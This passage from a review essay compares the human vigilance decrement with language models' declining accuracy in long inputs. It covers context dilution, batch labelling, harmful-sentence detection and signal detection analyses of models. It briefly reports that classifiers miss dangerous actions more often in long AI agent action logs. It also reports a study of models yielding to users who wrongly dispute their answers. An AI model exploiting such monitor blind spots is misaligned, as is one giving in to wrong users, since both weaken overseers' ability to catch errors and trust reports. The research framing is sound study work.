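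Liu found a similar loss from masking in two models on multiple-choice questions, then added a comparison missing from the earlier study. The models had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At the longest length, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time when the filler was visible, but only about half the time when it was masked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap in position numbers, which is unlike anything models see in training.

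Spaces may be a poor filler for the same reason. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9 with the same text masked, and 36.0 with spaces. Du and colleagues had chosen spaces because they considered them the least distracting filler. They also found losses of up to 20 points when the evidence came immediately before the question, but they had again put spaces in front of the evidence, which may explain part of the loss.

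So the case that length alone does harm is weaker than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. But Liu tested visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens only on finding a code, so a long input might still interfere with reasoning. The models that found codes in neutral text were also very small, and one of the five, OLMo-2-1B, got slightly worse with only 2,048 tokens of it.

Liu argues that the real cause is competition from other sentences in the text. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the measured loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right at least 97 percent of the time when there was no such sentence, and 25 to 52 percent of the time when there was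 at least one.

This is a questionable test of competition for attention, because if a text gives two codes for the river and marks neither as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Sentences that gave codes for other things, which a good reader could rule out, did little harm in the short contexts. Liu could not measure their effect in longer contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. The hard distractors that Gao and colleagues used are better evidence, because they left only one right answer.

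Attention weights predicted failure much better than length did. Across 126,473 trials, the weight left on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right code, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no probability until the weight fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short text, and then failed quickly. This threshold would explain why some dilution goes unnoticed. But Liu only observed the weights, so their decline may not have caused the failures. A second code for the river would draw weight away from the first even in a model that was reading properly.

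Du and colleagues tested a remedy that should help whichever explanation is right. They asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then gave it the recited text and the question in a fresh context. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the input contained 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on two tests of finding answers in documents, where it had less room to improve. The method depends on the recitation, because anything the model leaves out is missing from the fresh context.

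### Results from 2026

Newer models accept much longer inputs, and the performance of the better ones falls less as the input grows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. A model's combined score for lengths up to a million tokens was on average 24 percent lower than its combined score for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5 percent, and a version of GLM-4.7 dropped 60.5 percent.

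The average overstates the effect of length for models with smaller context windows. When an input was too long for a model, the test cut out the middle of the input, so part of the decline came from text the model never received.

The decline also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 85 to 50 out of 100 when it had to find one request among several similar ones in a long conversation, but it still scored 98 over the full range of lengths when it had to learn a task from examples in the input. Finding one item among near-copies should suffer most if competition matters more than length, although scores on questions about documents also fell steeply.

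*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 models tested at both lengths did worse at the longer one, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents did not mention, an error more like a false alarm than a miss. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers in 3 percent of cases at 32,000 tokens and 12 percent at 128,000.

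It is unclear how much extra reasoning can reduce this decline. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can apply new information from their input. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 percent of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, and 5 to 10 percent with contexts over 32,000, though the longer tasks may also have been harder. Extra reasoning helped more models on long contexts than on short ones.

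Bansal and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to find a single bug in a growing amount of code, or one error in a growing log of bank transactions. Extra reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Bansal and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning draws on the input through the same attention as its answer does, so reasoning that gives almost no weight to the bug can't contain much information about it. Larger models may do better because they attend to the evidence at least once and their reasoning then repeats it close to the answer, but neither study tested this.

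### When the model's own output fills the context

In a conversation, unlike in a long document, the model wrote part of the text. Each reply adds to the context and takes some weight away from the instructions at the start. Any mistake in a reply also becomes part of the input for the next one.

Length is only part of the problem in conversations too. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages over several rounds of requests, in contexts that could exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped fairly well with the growing length but still lost track of earlier requests, as did most of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well in the early rounds and much worse in the later ones.

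*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows how a model's own mistakes can override its instructions. The experiment used the n-back task, a test of human working memory. The model received 24 letters one at a time and had to compare each with the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. When told to go back two steps, Google's Gemma 2 27B usually began correctly, but about halfway through it was comparing each letter with the one immediately before it more often than with the right one.

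Hu and Lewis investigated why by writing some of Gemma's earlier answers themselves. The more answers they wrote for an easier one-step task instead of the assigned two-step task, the more likely Gemma was to continue with one-step answers, despite the instructions and a worked example. A history of correct answers influenced it less strongly. By editing the text, the researchers could produce a change that would look like boredom or tiredness in a person. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model they tested, kept to the two-step task almost perfectly. All these models are now old.

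Marwah and colleagues tried to detect such deterioration while it is happening. Their Fatigue Index is a weighted sum, recalculated as the model writes:

FI = 0.40 A + 0.35 E + 0.25 D

All three terms run from 0 to 1. A is one minus the attention weight, in the model's last layer, that the newest token gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. E rises when the model's uncertainty about the next token is too low or too high. D rises, up to a fixed limit, as the model's internal state drifts from its state at the end of the prompt.

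The main tests used 27,405 texts generated by OPT-2.7B, a small and dated model. The index correlated strongly with how repetitive a text was, at 0.82 to 0.86 depending on the set of questions. The correlation was only about 0.4 when the index was calculated from the first 20 tokens, so the index is better at recognising a decline than at predicting one. On one set, the index scored 0.976 at picking out the most repetitive quarter of the texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but uncertainty alone scored 0.954 and drift alone 0.929.

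Attention to the prompt scored 0.307, worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the formula. Marwah and colleagues gave it that weight because they expected it to matter most for following instructions, but they did not test this. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model forgets its instructions because it attends less to them.

The main result is also partly circular. Repetitive text makes the next word easy to predict, so low uncertainty and repetition are partly the same thing. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their validated claim to detecting repetitive text. The index doesn't cover false statements, or departures from instructions that don't show up as repetition. None of the texts was longer than 120 tokens, about a paragraph, which is much shorter than a long conversation. The index averaged over 0.8, and the proposed alarm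 threshold was 0.5, so for this model the alarm would have been on most of the time.

The same group has proposed ways to reverse the decline. Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *Chatsparent*, describe a chat program that displays the index and offers four interventions:

- When attention to the prompt falls too low, the program puts the original prompt back in front of the last 128 tokens and drops everything in between.
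- It can do the same at regular intervals, every 50 tokens, without waiting for a drop.
- It can adjust how randomly the software picks each token, to keep the model's uncertainty near a target.
- It can insert a one-line check on the task every 30 tokens.

The published results cover one question and one model, Falcon-7B. The index fell from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34, but the results don't include a measure of whether the answer improved. Putting the prompt back also has a drawback in a real conversation, because the program may drop something the user said after the first message.

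The evidence that a shorter context helps is somewhat better. *FronTalk* reports a trial on 12 dialogues in which Claude Sonnet 4 did better when the researchers limited its context, even to 10,000 tokens. It still did significantly worse than when it received a whole task in a single message.

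## Models set to find rare items in a long series

The model experiments most like human monitoring give a language model a long list of separate items and ask it to judge each one. Models usually do worse as the list grows, but few of these experiments can show whether they do worse on the later items in particular.

### Totals over as many as 2,000 items

Chen and colleagues asked sixteen models for exact totals, using items that every model had judged correctly when shown alone. The eight tasks included counting the odd numbers in a list, counting the people named in a set of sentences and adding up the answers to small sums. With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60 percent on every task except the sums. With 1,000 items or more, no model was right more than 40 percent of the time. Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, success rates ranged from 82 percent for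 GPT-5 to 38 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80 percent.

The researchers also shuffled the same items twice and got nearly the same success rates, so the results did not depend on the particular order of the items. Models may still judge items better at some points in a list than at others. All the items were easy, so a model that neglected the last hundred places would neglect a different hundred items after each shuffle and fail about as often.

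To see what kinds of error occurred, Chen and colleagues had twelve of the cheaper models write a judgment for every item before giving the total. In some runs the models misjudged items, and in others they judged every item correctly but gave the wrong total. Above 100 items, between a quarter and nearly half of the failures combined misjudged items with a miscount. Above 200 items, answers that the researchers' software could not read became much more common.

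Wrong judgments also clustered in a minority of runs. Grok 4 Fast misjudged at least one item in 22 percent of its runs, and those runs averaged 117 wrong judgments. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 13 percent and about 5. One possible cause is that a model skipped a line and then attached every later judgment to the wrong number.

Skipping an item without judging it is the model error most like an operator overlooking a blip. Models skipped items in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always when the list had 500 items or more. The model suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those runs, 19 of which were by GPT-5 Nano.

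Longer lists contain more text, so Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length separately by padding every item with a few bland sentences repeated seven times. The average item grew from about 136 tokens to 326, but success rates at each number of items stayed about the same. They also compared samples of unusually long and unusually short items. When the number of items was fixed, success had almost no correlation with length (between −0.05 and 0.12). Across all the data, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length.

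This is good evidence against length alone as the cause, at least at the lengths tested, but weaker evidence that the number of judgments matters in itself. The 1,000 film reviews all resemble one another, and similar text takes much more attention weight from a relevant passage than repeated sentences about green grass do. Adding reviews therefore increases both the number of judgments and the amount of competing text, while adding padding increases neither.

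### Whether each judgment gets worse

Part of the collapse comes from keeping the tally. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash could all look up an entry without error in tables of up to 1,000 rows, but it put their capacities for counting identical items at only 89, 115 and 352, respectively. A model could therefore judge every film review correctly and still report the wrong total.

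A small, constant error rate can also make a model much less likely to get an exact total right as a series gets longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors fit this pattern in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, a model that gets 90 percent of 50-step strings entirely right should get 81 percent of 100-step strings entirely right.

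All 19 curves, one for each combination of model and version of a task, fell faster than that. Hou and colleagues describe them with the formula

P(all N steps right) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is how fast that rate grows with length. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. If α is 1.03, the error rate per step is about 19 times higher in a 100-step string than in a string of one step. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Other formulas fitted about equally well, so the experiments establish that errors accelerate but not this particular law.

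The researchers scored only whether a whole string was right, so their results can't show whether the model made more errors towards the end, as the title's phrase "sustained focus" suggests. Their curves would look the same if every step, including the first, became harder in a longer string. Only an error rate that rises along the string would resemble a vigilance decrement.

Scoring each item separately avoids the problem with totals, and it shows a much smaller decline for some models. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models label 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt. Six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than 1.1 points at any batch size, while the Google and Alibaba models lost three or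 four points at 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because many of their answers were unreadable.

Smaller batches can also reduce accuracy. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with up to 64 questions per prompt. Their accuracy stayed close to the single-question level with fewer than 16 news stories to classify, or fewer than eight school maths problems, and fell sharply with larger batches. The batch size at which the item-count effect becomes serious therefore depends on the model and on how hard each judgment is.

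### Picking harmful sentences out of a list

Identifying a few target items by number resembles human monitoring more than computing a total does, because a model that misses one target can still find the others. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, into numbered lists and asked three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) for the numbers of the harmful ones. The main lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and 5 to 50 percent of the sentences in each were harmful. Every condition had 128 random lists.

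When harmful sentences were rarer, the models found a smaller share of them, and a larger share of the sentences they reported were harmless. They balanced these two kinds of error best when about a quarter of the list was harmful. They also found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when harmless ones were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, and when the list was made longer. Martin and Roger (2026) report in *Classifier Context Rot* that models also miss dangerous actions more often in long records of AI agents' actions than in short ones.

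Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested the effect of position by putting all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list, a quarter of which was harmful. Llama-3 found the most when they were in the first third and the fewest when they were in the last. A vigilance decrement would produce the same order, whereas models looking for a single passage often do best when it is near the start or end.

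The resemblance is weaker than it first appears. About three-quarters of the chosen third was harmful, so targets were common there. The model also had to write the numbers in ascending order after reading the whole list. If it stopped writing too early, it would omit targets from the end even if it had recognised them all.

### When reports match the number of targets

When asked about one sentence at a time, the same models flagged far too many sentences as toxic. Llama-3 flagged 37 percent of a set in which 11 percent were toxic. It caught 98 percent of the toxic sentences, but the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent. These rates give a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about −0.8, which is a very lenient criterion.

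When the models judged sentences in lists rather than one at a time, the share they flagged came much closer to the true share, but their hit rate was lower. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives a model a better idea of "how many" sentences are harmful, but not of "which ones". This resembles probability matching in people keeping watch, whose number of reports tends to fall towards the number of signals.

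As with people, matching the number of reports to the number of targets would lower a model's hit rate for rare targets, even with no loss of sensitivity. The table shows the size of the effect for a hypothetical observer that always matches and has a constant d′ of 2, at three of the target shares that Ghorbanpour and Fraser used.

| True share of targets | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
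|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| 25 percent | 0.74 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 5 percent | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.95 |

When a model reports as many items as there are targets, the share of its reports that are correct equals its hit rate, so both fall by the same amount. A stricter criterion could therefore fully explain the two declines that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found as targets became rarer.

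The effect of length is harder to explain this way. If the share of harmful sentences is fixed and the model still reports about the right number, each extra miss comes with an extra false alarm, and more of both means lower sensitivity. But the reports matched the true share only roughly, so confirming this would require the actual false-alarm rates in long lists.

The likeness to human matching is probably shallow, because an observer with no tendency to match can still seem to do it. Someone with a fixed hit rate of 0.70 and a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.10 would report 13 percent of events if 5 percent were signals, 25 percent if 25 percent were, and 40 percent if half were. The models' hit rate did rise as targets became more common, so they probably adjusted somewhat, but by less than the closeness between the share of items they reported and the share that were targets suggests.

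The answer format also changed. For a single sentence the model had to write yes or no, but for a list it wrote only the numbers of the harmful sentences, so it could pass over a sentence without writing anything. That alone could reduce reporting, whatever the model had inferred about how often sentences were harmful.

People adjust how readily they report a target as the watch goes on, whereas a model has the whole list before it writes its first number. Any estimate the model makes of how common the targets are can therefore affect its earliest reports as much as its latest.

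Models also do not generally respond in proportion to probabilities. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) contrasts this behaviour with always choosing the likeliest outcome. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers told models to give one of two answers with a stated probability. The models mostly gave whichever answer had the higher stated probability. When the stated probability of a word was 49 percent, they chose the other word every time. Randomising on instruction is very different from searching for harmful sentences, but the result suggests that whatever brings the share of items reported in a list close to the true share is specific to lists.

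### How neighbouring items change the verdict

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a model's judgment of an item depends on the other items in the prompt. They gave five open models 2,000 social-media comments to rate for harm and 2,000 school answers to grade, either one at a time or in random batches of 25. Regrouping the items into different random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4 percent. For four larger models, regrouping changed 6 to 15 percent.

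The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated harmful comments from harmless ones. They used AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a harmful comment gets a higher rating than a harmless one. It measures sensitivity and doesn't depend on how high a rating must be for the observer to flag a comment. The table compares AUROC with the share of comments flagged for four of the models.

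| Model | AUROC, alone | AUROC, batches | Flagged alone (percent) | Flagged in batches (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49 | 31 |
| Granite | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58 | 60 |
| GLM-4 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48 | 48 |

Gemma-4 and Granite separated the comments as well as before but flagged far fewer of them, which is consistent with a stricter criterion. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 points. GLM-4 separated the comments slightly less well but flagged the same number. So the reduced reporting that Ghorbanpour and Fraser saw in lists is common but not universal.

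Xie and Alanwar then looked for the source of the changes by editing the text partway through a model's answer. Replacing the verdicts the model had already written with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions. Replacing the neighbouring comments or answers instead changed 9 to 26 percent. Both the model's earlier verdicts and the items themselves therefore influence its later verdicts. Consistent with this, reordering the other items changed 4 percent of decisions about the first item in a batch, when the model had not yet written any verdicts, but 10 to 12 percent at the later places they tested.

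A model can change many of its yes-or-no decisions while still ranking the items almost as well. Xie and Alanwar show that small changes in score can have this effect because many items sit near the line between yes and no. In their statistical model, with the line at the median, the batch changes 4.5 percent of the decisions if it accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in scores, and 14.4 percent if it accounts for 10 percent. The effect is weaker when the items are clear, and new batches changed only 3 to 4 percent of the decisions on restaurant and shop reviews that the models could rate easily.

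Batches of 25 are too short to count as a watch. But in a long series of mostly harmless items, a model would write a long run of "harmless" verdicts. If its earlier verdicts pull later ones in the same direction, it would need more and more evidence to flag an item as the series went on. The experiment with swapped verdicts shows that earlier verdicts influence later ones, but not that this influence would build up over a long series.

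### Sensitivity and criterion in models

Other researchers have begun to apply signal detection theory directly to models, mostly with questions asked one at a time. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a single accuracy score can hide opposite behaviour. On a test of when to use a software tool, the small models Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it was needed, while Phi used it on most questions, including many where it wasn't.

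They asked 44 open models 1,880 questions about whether to use a physical tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or dangerously wet room. A rule scored each action from −3 to 3 according to how much closer it would bring the room to normal. They then fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

Here ΔU is the score, the slope a measures sensitivity, and the criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half. The curve is much like the psychometric curve for people judging the gap between two dots, but it has no term for lapses.

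Sensitivity usually rose with size within a family of models. The criterion did not depend on size in any simple way, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could estimate well, 18 were stricter than the rule. For a few other models, strictness was largely a bias toward the word "no", which the researchers detected by reversing the question so that "no" meant acting.

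The researchers could also move the criterion on purpose. Adding a fixed pattern to Mistral-24B's internal activations raised the share of questions on which it used tools from 37 to 55 percent and lowered its criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. When they trained four models to imitate versions of themselves altered in this way, the criterion shifted without a significant change in sensitivity. A model's readiness to report can therefore change while its ability to tell cases apart stays the same, as in people.

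Conversation can have a similar effect. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports how often models gave in to a user who disputed their answer. It counts giving in as a hit if the user was right and a false alarm if the user was wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna Pro.

| Type of pressure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.828 | 0.213 | 1.72 | −0.07 |
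| Citation | 0.697 | 0.140 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.555 | 0.053 | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| Plain or identity | 0.395 | 0.028 | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| Neutral | 0.048 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 1.98 |

Sensitivity hardly changed across the four kinds of pressure, while the criterion moved by more than one unit. The apparent large loss of sensitivity in the neutral condition is uncertain, because the model almost never gave in and the estimate depends on a handful of replies. The d′ for that condition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.30. Human vigilance research has the same problem when a false-alarm rate close to zero makes d′ unreliable.

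The simple formula for d′ may also fit models less well than people, because it assumes that the evidence curves for signals and non-signals have equal widths. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) analysed 168,000 answers by three small models to factual questions, treating correct answers as signals and the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The curves for correct and incorrect answers had clearly different widths, and the difference was greater in the two models tuned to follow instructions than is typical for human memory.

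Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, works like a person's criterion. Changing the temperature shifted the criterion but also changed measured sensitivity, partly because the model gives different answers at different temperatures. In one condition, raising the temperature improved the separation between right and wrong answers while the share of right answers fell from 59 to 34 percent. An experimenter who wants to change only a model's readiness to report will need another method.

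### What a true match for a watch would need

No published study appears to have measured a model's sensitivity, criterion and lapses block by block through a long series, though several come close. Pipal and colleagues divided their batches into fifths and compared accuracy by position, but they report the results only in their replication files, and accuracy alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. Chen and colleagues collected a judgment for every item in lists of up to 2,000, so sorting the errors by position would show whether accuracy was lower for later items.

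Hu and Lewis measured accuracy at every step of the letter-comparison task in which Gemma 2 27B switched to an easier comparison halfway through. But the series had only 24 letters, and accuracy was again the only measure.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, took a hypothesis directly from vigilance research and used much rarer signals than the other studies did. Three small models repeatedly made the same kind of tool call, which failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. Mao measured how much the models wrote about a failure and how confident they said they were. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at about 28 words, at a failure rate of one in 20, and settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates.

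This is weak evidence about detection, because the models did not have to decide whether each call had failed, so Mao did not fit a signal detection model. The length of an explanation could also change for reasons unrelated to noticing a failure. The models did not see the whole series, because the program cut off the history and replaced it with a summary to keep the context manageable. No random failures occurred at the three lowest rates, so Mao ran extra sessions with a guaranteed failure.

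The list experiments also differ from a watch because the model has all the items before it gives its first verdict, and because targets are more common. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main experiments, at least one sentence in 20 was harmful, five times the share of signals on Norman Mackworth's clock.

A closer match to a human vigilance task would send the model one item at a time, require a reply to each and keep the whole exchange in the context. If 1 percent of 1,000 items were signals, each quarter of the series would contain only two or three signals. But 200 such series would give about 500 signals and 49,500 non-signals per quarter, enough to estimate even a very low false-alarm rate. The experimenter could also put the same signal early in one series and late in another, starting the model from exactly the same state each time, which is impossible with a person, who would remember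 the first watch.

Lapses would be the hardest to measure, because measuring them requires signals that an attentive observer would not miss. In the tool questions that Dong and colleagues used, models were no more likely to answer yes to the most helpful actions than to slightly helpful ones, and the typical model answered yes to helpful actions only about half the time. So a signal that is strong for a person may not be strong for a model. Researchers could grade each signal by how reliably the model reports it when it appears alone, then measure how often the model misses the most reliably reported signals late in the series.

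## Whether the two declines share a cause

Nobody appears to have tested a language model on anything like a full watch, so the best evidence about a shared cause is how each decline responds to experimental changes. If one process caused both declines, a change that worsens or eases the decline in people should usually do the same in models. The table compares the effects of eight such changes. "Open" means that the model experiments described so far did not settle the question, though other researchers may have tested it.

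| Change | People on watch | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes with nothing to process | Time off the task restores detection. Detection still falls during a slow watch. | No effect, because a model computes nothing while it waits. |
| More events or items | Faster events increase the loss of sensitivity in some tasks. | Exact totals collapse. Accuracy on single items falls slightly in some models and steeply in others. |
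| Rarer signals | People miss more of them, and the gap can widen during the watch. | Small models find a smaller share. Whether the gap widens along a series is open. |
| A break, or a fresh context | Rest, a telephone call or another activity helps for a while. | A pause does nothing. A shorter context often helps. The effect of a restart halfway through a series is open. |
| Rewards and exhortation | Urging fails. One large stake can prevent a decline for ten minutes. | Open |
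| Feedback | It slows the decline for many people, sometimes even when it is inaccurate. | Open for long series. |
| Stimulants | Caffeine helps in some tasks. It also reverses the decline in rats. | No counterpart |
| Signals that come last | People usually miss these most. | Models often use a single passage best when it is near the end, but one small model found the fewest harmful sentences in the last third of a list. |

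Human monitors and language models are most alike in how the number of events and the rarity of signals affect them. They differ most clearly in the effect of time passing, which matters a great deal to people but cannot matter to a model.

Researchers could easily promise a model a reward, or tell it its score after every hundred items, but the model would receive either message as extra text, which can itself lower accuracy. The experiment would therefore need comparison runs with equally long messages about something else. Even a clear benefit would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on human writing may have learned that careful work tends to follow a promise of money.

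A break for a person works differently from a fresh context for a model, although the two remedies look alike. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' schedules, cites two studies in which attention improved for only about the first half hour after a break. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that rest and exercise restored vigilance to a similar degree, although the patterns of brain activity differed. A model would gain nothing from a change of activity in the same conversation, because the new task would add text to a context that already contained the first half of the series.

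### The shapes of the curves

On average, people's detection falls steeply at first and then levels off. Researchers often describe this with an exponential curve, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual people's results rarely fit one well.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found a curve of the same shape in small language models. The attention weight that one token gives another fell steeply as the distance between them grew to about 40 or 50 tokens, then levelled off. It fell by 88 to 92 percent in two of the models and 80 to 82 percent in a third. But this distance is measured backward from the token giving the attention, so the newest text gets the most weight. If detection followed this curve, a model would be best at detecting the most recent signal, whereas people late in a watch are usually worst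 at that.

People's performance drops most at the start of a task, whereas models measured through a long answer do well at first and decline later. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested how reliably models kept making the right word replacements as their answers grew, and fitted the results with a curve that stays flat and then falls. GPT-4o mini could write about 3,300 words before its share of correct replacements dropped below 95 percent. The estimate of about 12,000 words for 50 percent comes from extending the fitted curve. Hou and colleagues also found that models were nearly perfect at repeating a simple operation over short strings, but collapsed at longer ones.

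A mismatch between the two curves is only weak evidence against a shared cause, for the same reason that a match would be weak evidence for one. A model may answer correctly until the weight it gives the evidence drops below some threshold, as Liu's small models seemed to do. Until then, its accuracy would stay flat even as the underlying process got worse.

### Capacity as a share and capacity as a fuel

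A more serious argument for a shared cause is that people and models both have to divide a limited capacity among competing inputs. An observer divides attention between the display and everything else, and a model divides its attention weight among all the tokens in its context.

The limit can't be the size of the context window. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply after 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task, while such models have windows of 100,000 tokens or more. They suggest that errors at different places in an answer influence each other, and describe this with a model from the physics of magnets, but say the actual mechanism remains unknown.

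That leaves two meanings of "limited capacity". One is a fixed amount that the inputs share, as with attention weight. The other is a supply that work uses up. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* uses this meaning to explain why security analysts get worse faster when information arrives faster. It compares the analyst to a driver, who gets less far on a tank of fuel at high speed. The simplest formula for such a supply is

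R = R₀ − un + rt

where R is the amount left, R₀ is the amount at the start, n is the number of events judged, u is the amount that each judgment uses, t is the time in minutes, and r is the amount recovered per minute.

Suppose an observer starts with 100 units of fuel, uses 0.05 on each event and recovers 0.5 a minute. After 1,350 events in 45 minutes, 55 units are left. If the same events are spread over 90 minutes, 77.5 are left. A 12-minute break would add 6. These numbers are invented, but any fuel theory has to include some recovery over time, or it could not explain why rest helps.

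A language model's attention weights depend on the tokens currently in its context, so earlier work affects them only through the text it left there. Deleting irrelevant text immediately raises the weight on the remaining text, while waiting has no effect.

"Limited capacity" can mean a supply that gets used up or a fixed total that is divided, and only the second meaning can apply to a model. Psychologists disagree about which applies to people. According to depletion theory, monitoring uses up the observer's capacity. According to resource-control theory, the total stays constant, but the observer's own thoughts take a growing share of it.

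*Instruction Capacity* separates two limits even within a model: how many replacement rules the model can follow, and how far into its answer it can keep performing well without those rules. It calls the second limit "fatigue", but that limit is a position in the text, so waiting would not change it.

It is hard to explain both declines with the share theory, because different things take the share in each. In a model, the earlier items crowd out the relevant one because they are still in the context. An observer's screen has no more on it in the second hour than in the first. According to the theory, the observer instead feels a growing pull from unrelated thoughts, which a model does not have between one item and the next.

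An older explanation of the human decline comes closer to what happens in models. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Michael Posner suggested in the 1970s that people become less alert in general when events arrive slowly, and that when events arrive quickly, the repetition makes the brain less efficient at processing signals that resemble them. The second process resembles the competition among similar passages in a model's context.

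Posner's evidence for this was weak. He relied on a figure that compared how often people detected signals late in an 80-minute watch with the brain's responses to sounds in a different experiment, and he didn't mark which points came from which experiment. Also, a nerve pathway that has become less responsive should recover after a period without the repeated event, whereas a model's earlier items do not fade in this way. But his suggestion implies that the decline should be smaller when the signal looks less like the events around it, which researchers could test in both people and models.

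### Adaptation to what is usually worth attending to

Adaptation would be a different kind of common cause. Salvatore and colleagues use it to explain both the models' U-shaped curve and human forgetting. News stories, emails and social media posts tend to return to recent subjects, so it makes sense to remember recent things best.

There is good evidence that people on watch adapt too. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared a task that had 16 targets in each 110-second block with one that had only two. In the first block, people missed 29 percent of the frequent targets and 40 percent of the rare ones. Over the next few blocks, the miss rate for frequent targets fell and levelled off at about 17 percent, while the rate for rare targets kept rising and reached 76 percent in the final block.

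With only two targets in a block, the figure for any single block is uncertain. But the gap was clear from the fourth block onwards, and time on task alone cannot explain it, because blocks lasted equally long in both tasks. Rare targets make people attend less or report less. People may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, judge that the task isn't worth the effort, or become less alert when there is little to do.

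Adaptation, though, is a very general common cause. Any system shaped by learning or evolution is likely to favour recent information if such information is usually more useful. A shared cause this general gives little reason to think that a remedy for one decline would help the other.

The two adaptations also happen at different times. A model adapts mostly during training, and its weights stay fixed while it reads a long text. Observers adapt during the watch, as they learn how rarely signals appear. Searchers in Jeremy Wolfe's experiments kept a better criterion after brief periods in which targets were common and they received feedback. Similar periods might also change a model's reporting, since its output depends on its context, but only while that text remained there.

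The adaptation that Salvatore and colleagues describe favours the most recent items, the ones people tend to miss late in a watch.

### Naming colours in a long list

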